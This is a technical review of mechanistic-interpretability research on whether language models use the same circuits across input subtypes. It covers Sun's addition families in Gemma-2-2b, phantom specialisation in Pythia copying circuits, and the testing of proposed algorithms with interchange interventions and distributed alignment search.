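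The average is over pairs of subtypes drawn at random, in proportion to how often each occurs in the task. The minimum is over the ways of dividing the task that the researcher chose to test, such as by digit count and by whether the sum needs a carry. Here ε is a lower limit on similarity, whereas in the 2024 definition it was an upper limit on distance. The new definition also uses the average pair instead of the worst one, so a model can still count as stable if a few subtypes are very different.

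Weighting subtypes by frequency can hide differences between their circuits. If we pick both numbers at random from those below 100 million, about 81% of sums have two eight-digit numbers. Most random pairs of sums would then compare that subtype with itself, which gives a similarity of 1. The average similarity would be about 0.67 even if the correlation between different subtypes were always zero. Sun's addition study avoids this problem by comparing the subtypes pair by pair.

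### Addition in Gemma-2-2b

Sun computed a soft circuit for each of the 64 subtypes, giving the model three worked examples of the same subtype before each sum. At a threshold of 0.6, the subtypes formed roughly five families:

- both numbers have the same number of digits;
- the numbers differ by one digit;
- the first number is longer;
- the second number is longer;
- the second number has a single digit.

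The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 there was only one family, and near 1 every subtype formed its own. About 80% of the families appeared between 0.58 and 0.79, so 0.6 lies in the range where a small change in threshold affects the number most. The split between sums with a longer first number and sums with a longer second number appeared at a lower threshold, between 0.5 and 0.53.

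Equivalence in this sense is not transitive. If subtypes 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.6, and so do subtypes 2 and 3, the correlation between 1 and 3 could be anywhere from 0.6² − (1 − 0.6²) = −0.28 to 1. So if families are groups of subtypes joined by chains of equivalent pairs, as Sun's diagrams suggest, one family can contain very different circuits. Sun takes the single family at 0.4 as a sign that no two subtypes rely on entirely separate components, which may be true but doesn't follow.

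Accuracy, measured on 1,000 sums per subtype, partly matched the families. Gemma-2-2b was more accurate when the longer number came first, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points compared with the same digit counts in the other order. Sun argues that a model that had learned that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* would use equivalent circuits for both orders and be equally accurate on them. Accuracy also dropped sharply between some neighbouring subtypes in different families, such as from adding two six-digit numbers to adding a six-digit and a seven-digit number.

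Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly. Sun fitted the decline with a curve based on 0.95^(*ax*), where *x* is the number of digits. This formula assumes that the model builds long sums out of one-digit sums and gets each of those right about 95% of the time. *R*² was above 0.99 for both families tested. But *a* is a free parameter, so the formula can match any exponential curve, whatever the accuracy on one-digit sums. The curve also has two other free parameters, and each family tested has only eight subtypes. The fit is therefore evidence of a smooth decline, which a model could produce with one procedure or several.

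The 2024 study by Sun and colleagues partly supports the families. They also found that sums of equal-length numbers and sums with a single-digit number differed from the rest, although they scored only attention heads, restored values rather than destroying them, and used a different correlation. They had proposed these groups based on the model's accuracy, before examining its circuits. They suggest that the model recalls the sums of single digits from memory and reuses the circuit for this in longer sums, but they did not identify the algorithm behind any of the groups.

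### Logical expressions

A difference between circuits is not always a fault. Sun also studied how phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, evaluates logical expressions with and without brackets. Sun measured how similar the circuits were within each group, then shuffled circuits between the groups and measured again. Shuffling made the circuits within a group less similar, which suggests that the model handles the two groups differently.

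This happened for expressions containing only "not", those with "not" and "and", and those with "not", "and" and "or". Adding brackets to expressions with only "not" reduced accuracy by 40% and often reversed the model's prediction, although it should have made no difference. Adding brackets to the other expressions affected accuracy much less.

The circuits differed in all three cases, so Sun had to use the rules of logic to decide which difference was a fault. Even for "not" alone, we should expect some difference from a model that handles brackets perfectly, because it has to read the brackets before it can ignore them, and the connections that read them aren't needed when there are no brackets. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of a fault than the difference in circuits.

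### Random splits and chain of thought

Sun also tested whether circuits become more stable with chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-2-9b had to judge statements about sport, such as the claim that the footballer Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown. These statements have no obvious subtypes, so Sun divided them into five groups at random.

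With chain of thought, both models became more accurate, and the circuits for the five random groups became significantly more similar. But the mix of statements in these groups differs only by chance, so comparing them measures how much the soft circuit varies from one sample to another, as Sun acknowledges. Chain of thought may have made the reasoning more consistent, but it also makes the response longer, and averaging over more tokens could give steadier scores even if the reasoning were no more consistent.

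### How much the scores vary by chance

A random-split baseline would have been useful in the addition study, but Sun reports none in the main text or the appendices. It would involve scoring the same subtype twice, with fresh sums each time, and correlating the two soft circuits. If that correlation were 0.95, a correlation of 0.5 between different subtypes would be a real difference. If it were only 0.6, a threshold of 0.6 would sometimes separate two samples of the same subtype.

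Work on other tasks suggests that chance variation can be large. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly resampled the prompts for three language tasks and used EAP-IG to search for a circuit each time in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Two circuits for the same model and task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, below the 0.8 that Méloux et al. tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

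This figure measures the overlap between hard circuits rather than the correlation between soft ones, so it is not directly comparable with Sun's threshold. But the connections' scores also varied from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores in GPT-2 small, without the gradient shortcut, a connection's score typically varied by about half its average. With the basic form of edge attribution patching, the variation was often larger than the average.

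Noise lowers the correlation between two soft circuits even if the underlying circuits are identical. The expected correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the repeat correlations of the two subtypes. If the true correlation is 1 and the repeat correlations are 0.9 and 0.5, the expected correlation is about 0.67. If both repeat correlations are 0.5, it is about 0.5, and the two subtypes would fail Sun's test at the 0.6 threshold despite having the same circuit.

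Low accuracy may itself make the scores noisier, though this is an inference that Sun's data do not test. When a model has low confidence in an answer, the effect of removing a connection may depend more on the particular numbers in the sum. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, offer some indirect support from language tasks. When a change of prompt had little effect on a model's output, the importance scores were spread more evenly over the connections. Noise can more easily change the ranking of scores that are close together. Low accuracy on hard sums could therefore make their circuits appear different, rather than different circuits causing the low accuracy.

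However, noise is unlikely to explain all of Sun's families. Independent noise in a subtype's scores would weaken its correlation with every other subtype, so it would not make sums with a longer second number, on which the model does worse, resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.

Wu and colleagues also developed a more stable scoring method. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at each step between the two inputs, whereas their method weights each gradient by how much the connection's value changes during that step. The circuits it found on repeated samples overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

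Even with the steadier method, different wordings of a task led to different circuits. In one task, GPT-2 small must choose a singular verb after "The book on the table" and a plural one after "The books on the table". The prompts followed several sentence patterns, which fell into two groups. Circuits for individual prompts overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

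Wu and colleagues conclude that the model has redundant algorithms for the same task. They tried to reduce the redundancy by using models with most of their weights set to zero, which might force different sentence patterns to share a circuit. The circuits for different patterns overlapped more in these models. But in one of the two tasks, the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a comparable amount, so the models may have been using the same few parts for everything.

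### Circuits for single prompts

A soft circuit is an average, so it can hide differences within a subtype. A connection with an effect of 1 on half the sums and 0 on the others gets the same score as one with an effect of 0.5 on every sum. To separate such cases, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a circuit for each of 1,000 inputs and keeps the components that appear in at least a chosen share of those circuits. A 90% threshold excludes a component that matters on only half the inputs.

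Researchers can also group the circuits found for individual prompts, without choosing subtypes first. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, February 2026) does this with a method called ACC++, which needs only one ordinary run of the model on each prompt and no second prompt to supply replacement values.

ACC++ starts with the attention heads that directly affect the answer and works backwards. Each head gives a weight to every token it could read from. For a token with a high weight, ACC++ breaks the residual stream into the contributions of earlier components. It then calculates which contributions it would have to remove to bring the weight below a threshold. Those contributions become connections in the circuit, and ACC++ repeats the analysis on any attention heads that produced them.

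The researchers applied ACC++ to a task in which the model completes a sentence with a name. After "Anna and Tom reached the park, and Tom handed a ball to", for example, the next word should be "Anna". They wrote 15 versions of the sentence and put the two names in either order at the start, with 100 prompts for each combination. They then grouped the circuits by overlap:

- In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups, according to whether the recipient's name came first or second.
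- In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of groups, mostly according to the wording.
- In Gemma-2 2B, they showed some tendency to separate by name order, but no clean split.

The same change of format can therefore matter a lot in one model and very little in another. Pythia-160M might use the same circuit for subtypes that GPT-2 small handles with different circuits.

In GPT-2 small, an attention head in the tenth layer helps to copy the recipient's name in both groups, but it uses different information in each. When the recipient comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the tenth-layer head responds to that mark. When the recipient comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Another language model produced these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues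 treat them as suggestive rather than conclusive.

Comparing only components could miss this difference, because the same head appears in both circuits. The groups generally became clearer when the researchers compared connections instead of components, and clearer still when they compared the signals that each connection carried. Similarly, they found that a multilingual model used many of the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but often with different signals.

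ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to produce its output. That would be a serious gap in a study of arithmetic, where MLP blocks seem to do much of the computation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses another method that groups examples by circuit, without labels. In a Llama model, this method put three variants of an arithmetic task into separate groups. It put some variants of other tasks in the same group, so it doesn't simply separate every variant.

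### From similar circuits to generalisation

Sun concludes that circuit stability can predict generalisation. The evidence for addition is a match between circuit families and accuracy in one model, and Sun doesn't report a coefficient for its strength. The circuits and accuracy also come from the same 64 subtypes, so the study doesn't test whether circuits on short sums predict accuracy on longer ones.

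The ACC++ study is evidence against a simple link between different circuits and failure. Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that GPT-2 small answered correctly, so both groups of circuits produced correct answers. Different circuits may also carry out the same computation. Sun accepts this but argues that duplicate mechanisms are themselves a weakness. Similar circuits do not guarantee success either, since a model doing addition could ignore carries in the same way at every length.

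There is stronger evidence from image classifiers. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compared 48 of them on a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained each classifier on three of these styles and tested it on the fourth. From the familiar styles alone, they computed a score:

average similarity of circuits for the same class in different styles − average similarity of circuits for different classes

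A classifier scores high if it uses similar circuits for a painted dog and a photographed dog, but different circuits for a dog and a horse. Subtracting the second average stops it from scoring high by using one circuit for everything.

The score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the unfamiliar style, compared with 0.73 for a much simpler predictor, accuracy on familiar styles. The circuits therefore seem to provide information that ordinary test results do not. But this result required several familiar styles. With only one, the correlation was about 0.4 to 0.5.

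Banerjee and colleagues prove that a classifier with perfect accuracy in every style must have circuits that meet their standard. For imperfect classifiers, they assume that better accuracy goes with a higher score, and check this against their data. The 48 classifiers are not independent, since they combine four network designs, four training methods and three ways of limiting overfitting. Classifiers trained with a method meant to find features that hold across styles tended to have high scores and high accuracy. But the score also ranked the network designs well when the training method was the same, so the training method doesn't fully explain the link between score and accuracy.

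In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) use changes in circuits to predict how well vision transformers cope with unfamiliar images, and their measure tracks performance better than existing ones. In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use activation patching to measure how consistently a network's internal values respond when one part of the input changes. They prove that a network with a high score on its training data can lose only a limited amount of accuracy on new combinations of familiar parts. A longer sum goes beyond such combinations because it also has digits in positions that the network may never have had to handle.

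To run an equivalent of the image study on addition, researchers would take many models with known training data and compare the circuits each model uses for sums of different lengths, say one to eight digits. They would then test whether the similarity of a model's circuits predicts its accuracy on longer sums better than its accuracy on the short sums does.

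## When different circuits carry out the same computation

In a June 2026 study, Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits for copying rare and common words that seem specialised, but each works almost as well on the other's inputs as on its own. They call this *phantom specialisation*. It could also occur in Gemma-2-2b's addition circuits, because Sun sorted them into families by comparing the scores of their connections and did not run one family's circuit on another family's sums.

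### Copying rare and common words

The copying task applies the same rule to different words. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model has to produce the target. For example, if the prompt is "lamp river coat stone fish bread", then ten unrelated words, then "lamp river coat stone fish", the right answer is "bread".

In four of the five conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band. Words in the rarest band occur about 2 times per million tokens of the training data, and those in the most common band about 100 times. The fifth condition, a control, mixed the bands by choosing words in proportion to their frequency. The researchers used only lower-case words and gave every band the same mix of word lengths, so that the bands would differ mainly in frequency.

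They tested five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they drew three separate sets of prompts and extracted a circuit from each, for a total of 75.

Their extraction method, ACDC, tests the model's connections one at a time. It replaces a connection's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the five repeated words, so there is nothing to copy. If the model's output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. The circuits for the largest model kept only 2.8% of its connections. In models with more than 70 million parameters, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band. With their circuits removed, the models got almost nothing right.

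### Running each circuit on the other bands

Circuits from different bands had different connections. In the largest model, their average Jaccard overlap was 0.366. But two circuits extracted from different sets of prompts in the same band overlapped by only 0.385, so most of the mismatch between bands also appeared when the extraction was repeated within a single band.

A small extra difference between bands remained in all five models, and it was too consistent to be chance. To find out whether it mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each band's circuit on the prompts of every other band (*cross-condition transfer tests*). They also took the connections that appeared in all five conditions, which they call the universal core, and added the connections specific to one band. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the added connections gained.

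| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The added connections helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own, while the same number of random connections gained only 1 to 3 points. This suggests that the added connections don't do something that only rare words need.

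The universal core did not work well alone, especially in the largest model, where it kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. These models can therefore do the task with connections that most conditions share.

The band-specific connections did help their own band slightly more, by about 2 to 3 points. The paper attributes this to the method used to remove the other connections, because the advantage disappeared when the removed values were replaced with zeros. But zeros left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so there was little room for an advantage to appear. With average values instead, the own-band advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, though it was not statistically significant. A small amount of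 real specialisation is still possible.

Transfer also worked better in one direction. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92% on the more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands got only 72% on the rarer ones. Rare words may need extra processing, but the difference could also arise because the rare-word circuits were larger, and a larger circuit is likely to contain more of the components needed for any given input.

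### Swapping internal values between bands

The researchers also ran a test that did not use the extracted circuits. They took the residual stream at the last position of a prompt in one band, put it into a run on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model produced the first prompt's target word. At the best layer, it did so at least 94% of the time in every model above 70 million parameters. Swaps between bands succeeded about as often as swaps within a band, with rates within 0.4 points of each other.

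This is weaker evidence of a shared computation than it may seem. In these models, the best layer was always in the last fifth of the network. By then the model has often computed its answer, so the swap may transfer a finished answer rather than an intermediate step. Two different procedures could represent their answers in the same form.

The one clear effect of word frequency was that the models settled on rare words later, about 78% to 90% of the way through their layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words.

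### Keeping whole components or single connections

The result of a transfer test depends on which connections researchers keep when they run a circuit. In *edge-level evaluation*, they keep only the selected connections. In *source-level evaluation*, which is more common, they keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection.

The choice can greatly affect a circuit's measured accuracy. An attention head in an early layer writes to the residual stream, and hundreds of later components can read what it wrote. Even if ACDC selects only one of those connections, source-level evaluation restores all of them, so a circuit that lacks important connections can still perform well. In the largest Pythia model, the universal core got about 12% of prompts right with only its own connections and about 97% with all the outgoing connections of its components, a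 difference of 85 points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points.

Source-level evaluation would make a transfer test too easy to pass. If two circuits use the same components but connect them differently, the evaluation restores the missing connections, and both circuits appear to work on every input subtype.

### A model with two rules

A transfer test is useful only if it fails when the procedures are different. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on their task in which one cue calls for copying and another for memorised lookup. Seven learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the attention heads after the first layer disrupted copying but not lookup, and disabling the MLP blocks did the reverse.

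In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore distinguish two procedures that use different kinds of component, but they might miss a subtler difference, such as one between two rules that share most of their heads.

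### Shorter prompts and a second task

One variant of the copying task comes closer to comparing sums of different lengths. The researchers removed the ten unrelated words from the prompts and extracted new circuits from Pythia-160M. The circuits for short and full-length prompts had an overlap of only 0.54. Yet the full-length circuit got 88.9% of the short prompts right, compared with 82.7% for the circuit extracted from short prompts.

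They also repeated the main transfer tests on subject–verb agreement. After "The curtains near the scaffold", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Connections specific to one band helped the other bands 94% to 99% as much as they helped their own band. Circuits did significantly better on their own band in only one of the five models, where the difference was 1.9 points.

In the agreement task, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models. This supports the view that the rare-word circuits transferred better in the copying task because they were larger. The researchers did not repeat the swaps of internal values for the agreement task.

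Neither task's results rule out small differences. In the copying task, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes each connection for all token positions at once, so two bands could use the same connection at different positions and still have identical circuits. The researchers also did not test for specialised features inside a component.

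### Why one computation has many circuits

Extraction can produce different circuits because models are redundant and ACDC removes connections one at a time, never restoring one it has removed. Suppose connections A and B can each carry the information needed for the right answer, and ACDC removes any connection whose removal changes the output by less than 0.0010. On one set of prompts, removing A changes the output by 0.0009, so ACDC removes it. B is then the only route left, and ACDC keeps it. On another set, removing A changes the output by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps A. It can then remove B, because A still supplies the answer. The two circuits share no connections, although they come from the same model.

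The larger Pythia models seem to have many such connections. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band, but the circuits worked as well on one another's prompts as on their own. The band-specific connections also tended to be marginal, as most ranked too low on a separate measure of importance to enter a circuit of the same size.

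The circuits may vary because the models have separate backup mechanisms, because the extraction is noisy, or because many different subsets of one mechanism are each enough to carry out the computation. To test for backups, researchers would have to disable several of the circuits together.

Soft circuits score each connection with all the others in place. This avoids greedy pruning, but redundancy still affects the scores. If A and B can replace each other, both get low scores, and small differences can then change the ranks that Sun compares.

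Even an exhaustive search can find many circuits that reproduce a network's answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly, and they could interpret each circuit, on average, as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates.

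They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for each in the network. For example, one can compute XOR as "at least one input is true, and not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They found 159 ways to match one or the other algorithm to the network's internal values, with perfect matches for both.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

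XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Sums of eight-digit numbers are a much more demanding test and would probably eliminate many of the alternative explanations. But the Pythia results suggest that researchers can find more than one working circuit even in much larger networks.

### Shared components that do different work

Conversely, a model can use the same components in two tasks without doing the same thing in both. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), an early study of reuse, has examples of both real and misleading similarity. It compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The first is the name task that Franco and colleagues also used, in which the model has to name the person who receives the ball. In the second, the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour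 of one of them. Of the 32 attention heads that were important in at least one task, 25 (78%) were important in both.

In both tasks, some of the shared heads detect that a word has appeared before, and others copy a word from the prompt into the answer. But the model uses the repetition in opposite ways, because it has to avoid the repeated name in the name task and give the colour of the repeated object in the colour task.

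Merullo and colleagues also found heads that were active in both tasks but useful in only one. In the name task, three *inhibition heads* stop later heads from copying the repeated name. In the colour task, the same heads acted against right and wrong colours alike, and replacing their output slightly improved the model's preference for the right answer. When the researchers adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit worked more as it does in the name task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

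Overlap between circuits can still be informative, particularly when a model does well on one kind of input and badly on another. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic problems written in digits and the same problems written in words. For each format, they identified the most important 1% of units in the MLP blocks.

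| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005. Models with more overlap between digits and English words were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. Models that barely used their digit units on a problem almost always got it wrong, but those that did use them could still fail.

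These results are compatible with phantom specialisation. In the copying task, the larger models got at least 93% right in every band, so there was no failure that the differences between circuits could account for. De Varda and colleagues, by contrast, compared formats on which accuracy varied widely. They also acknowledge that finding shared units does not establish what those units compute.

The amount of overlap depends on how many units researchers count. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that a small core of neurons serves arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems, but that the less important a neuron is, the more specific it is to one format.

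Two tasks may also share components just because their prompts or answers look alike. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), both tasks end in a yes or no, so the comparison cannot separate shared reasoning from a shared way of producing the answer. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) includes a control for similar prompts, in which the model sees the same equation as in the arithmetic task but does not have to calculate the result. It also measures how much the circuits overlap and how well each circuit works on the other tasks.

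### Testing the addition families

Sun's families are not yet evidence that Gemma-2-2b has several algorithms for addition. Sun also built hard circuits from the 200 highest-scoring connections for each subtype and found that circuits in the same family shared many connections, but this is also a comparison of structure.

A transfer test would first need circuits that work on the subtype of sum they were extracted from. Two hundred connections are only about 0.25% of those in Gemma-2-2b. Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG, the scoring method Sun used, to build circuits the same size as their ACDC circuits. In models with at least 160 million parameters, these EAP-IG circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy. Researchers would also need to extract several circuits for each subtype, each from new sums, to measure how much the circuits vary by chance.

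Researchers could take the circuit for sums with a seven-digit number first and a two-digit number second, test it on sums in the opposite order, and then do the reverse. They should keep only the connections in the circuit being tested, compare circuits of similar size, and allow for Gemma-2-2b's lower accuracy when the longer number comes second. Suppose the full model gets 60% of those sums right and the circuit found on them gets 54%. If the circuit from the other order gets 52%, the two are practically interchangeable. If it gets 5%, the model needs some connections that this circuit lacks.

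A circuit found on one input subtype may clearly fail on another even if the model uses the same algorithm for both. For example, the model might run column addition through a different set of attention heads for each order of the two numbers, or need extra connections to find the digits of a longer second number. A circuit could also work on both subtypes when the algorithms differ. The circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B serves all four arithmetic operations, so an addition circuit that kept whole MLP blocks might also work on subtraction. To compare algorithms, researchers also have to test intermediate values such as carries.

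Researchers may be able to compare two models' algorithms without first describing them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) alter parts of a model that do not matter for the task, which should produce variants that use the same algorithm. They then check whether the model's internal representations are closer to those of its variants than to those of a second model. If the variants are no closer, they count the two models' algorithms as equivalent.

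Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on six hand-built algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. A graded score could help with the problem of grain, since two algorithms can be partly alike. They also used the method to compare GPT-2 on two different tasks, so researchers could try using it to compare how one model does short and long sums.

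### Whether duplicate mechanisms are a weakness

Sun considers duplicate mechanisms a weakness because they make the model's shortest description longer, and a longer description gives a weaker guarantee of generalisation.

A standard guarantee of this kind applies to a model that takes *L* bits to describe, in a code fixed before training, and that learns from *m* independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

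error on new inputs ≤ error on training inputs + √((*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*m*)

With a million examples, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 10,000, the error on new inputs is at most 5.9 percentage points above the training error. If duplicate mechanisms double *L*, the limit rises to 8.3 points.

But a higher limit does not mean that the model makes more errors. Duplicates also do not necessarily increase *L*. Two copies of column addition compute the same function as one, so a code that describes functions could describe column addition once, although a code that lists every weight would have to include both copies. Sun's argument is therefore stronger when the model uses different algorithms than when it duplicates one. The argument also assumes that the model really contains duplicates, but some differences between circuits may come only from how the circuits were extracted.

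The guarantee also covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the training examples. If a model were trained on sums of up to eight digits, the guarantee would not cover sums of twenty digits.

The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model had less consistent circuits than the 70-million-parameter model but performed better, contrary to what Sun's argument might lead us to expect. In the larger model, 27% of a circuit's connections appeared in all five conditions, compared with about 74% in the smaller one. The larger model got at least 93% of the copying prompts right, while the smaller one got 30% to 67%, depending on the band. The models differ in too many ways for this to be a direct test, but less consistent circuits do not necessarily mean worse performance.

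Sun's argument about limited capacity is more relevant to long sums, but it applies only to algorithms that each work at certain lengths. It would not apply to a model with two copies of column addition that both work at any length.

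## Testing a proposed algorithm by swapping intermediate values

Researchers can test whether a model uses one algorithm for both short and long sums by applying interchange interventions to its intermediate values. These tests are based on *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a value in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching value in the network.

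### A sum of three numbers

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this test to sums of three numbers from 1 to 10. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it got every sum right, without knowing how it did so. It might, for example, add the first two numbers and then the third. Written as a causal model, this algorithm has two rules:

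- *P* = *X* + *Y*
- *O* = *P* + *Z*

*X*, *Y* and *Z* are the inputs, *P* is an intermediate value and *O* is the answer.

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. Suppose the base is 2 + 3 + 4, so *P* is 5 and the answer is 9. The source is 5 + 1 + 7, so *P* is 6 and the answer is 13. Putting the source's *P* into the base gives 6 + 4 = 10.

The researcher then makes the matching change in the network by activation patching. They take the part of the network's internal state that they think holds *X* + *Y* and copy it from the source run into the base run. If the network then answers 10, which is the answer to neither original sum, this is evidence that the copied part holds *X* + *Y* and that the later layers add *Z* to it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls the predicted answer the *counterfactual label*.

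Merely reading *X* + *Y* from the network would be weaker evidence, because a network can hold information it never uses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. For example, if the network's stored value for 5 + 1 were 7, it would answer 14 to 5 + 1 + 7, and the wrong intermediate value would explain the error.

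A single swap can't show which algorithm the network uses. Suppose the network instead adds the last two numbers first. The source's *Y* + *Z* is 8, and putting that into the base gives 2 + 8 = 10, the same output the proposed algorithm predicts. Changing the source to 5 + 1 + 8 leaves the proposed algorithm's prediction at 10 but changes the alternative's to 11. Researchers therefore need many pairs of inputs for which the candidate algorithms predict different outputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises the usual way of scoring swaps for checking only the causal model's output, not its variables or rules.

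### Finding where the network holds a value

A network often spreads a value over many neurons, each of which also helps hold other values. In a toy case, suppose two neurons hold *S* + 2*Z* and 2*S* − *Z*, where *S* = *X* + *Y*. These values are 13 and 6 for the base, and 20 and 5 for the source. Later layers can recover the answer as (3 × first neuron + second neuron)/5, which gives 9 for the base.

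Swapping the first neuron alone gives an answer of 13.2, and swapping the second alone gives 8.8. Neither is 10, because each swap changes both *S* and *Z*. To change only *S*, from 5 to 6, the researcher has to set the first neuron to 14 and the second to 8, which gives an answer of 10.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such combinations automatically. It learns a rotation of the network's internal space, so that some of the new axes line up with the proposed intermediate value. The swap then replaces only the base's position along those axes:

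*h*_new = *h*_base + *R*ᵀ(*R* *h*_source − *R* *h*_base)

Each *h* is a vector of internal values, and the rows of *R* are the chosen axes, which are at right angles to each other. The toy case has one axis, *R* = (1, 2)/√5, and the formula turns (13, 6) into (14, 8).

DAS learns the rotation *R* by making many swaps, comparing the network's answers with the causal model's predictions, and adjusting *R* to bring the answers closer to the predictions. The network's weights stay fixed. Pîslar and colleagues searched each layer's residual stream this way, using up to 256 axes.

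A swap can also create an internal state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with this problem. In the toy case, (14, 8) is the natural state for 5 + 1 + 4, but swapping only the first neuron makes *S* equal to 6.4, which is not the sum of any two whole numbers. A network's response to such a state may reveal little about how it normally works.

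*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network and the causal model agree:

IIA = (1/|*D*|) Σ 1[*N*(*b*, *s*) = *C*(*b*, *s*)]

*D* is the set of tested pairs, each with a base *b* and a source *s*. *N*(*b*, *s*) is the network's answer after the swap, and *C*(*b*, *s*) is the causal model's answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

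Pîslar and colleagues tested seven causal models at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. In three of them, the layer holds just one of the numbers *X*, *Y* and *Z*. In another three it holds the sum of two of the numbers, and in the last it holds the sum of all three. Up to layer 4, they could find each number separately, so the network had not yet added anything. At layer 11, they could find only the full sum.

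In the layers in between, the causal models for separate numbers and for pairs fitted only partly. Of the pair models, *X* + *Y* fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes the input from left to right and can use *X*, but not *Z*, when it reaches *Y*.

The full-sum model had perfect IIA at every layer, including those before the network had done any addition. The model predicts only that the network will give the source input's answer after the swap. This will happen if the swap moves enough information about all three numbers, whatever algorithm the network uses. Pîslar and colleagues call the full-sum model the *trivial model*.

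### What an accuracy of 70% can mean

An IIA of 70% could mean that the causal model is a rough fit for all inputs, with every swap having a 70% chance of success. It could also mean that the model fits 84% of inputs perfectly and is useless for the rest. If a swap works only when both inputs are in the first group, it will work for 0.84 × 0.84, or about 70%, of pairs. For a study of input subtypes, these are very different findings. When there are only two possible answers, the causal model might also reach 70% by explaining 40% of swaps and matching half of the other 60% by chance.

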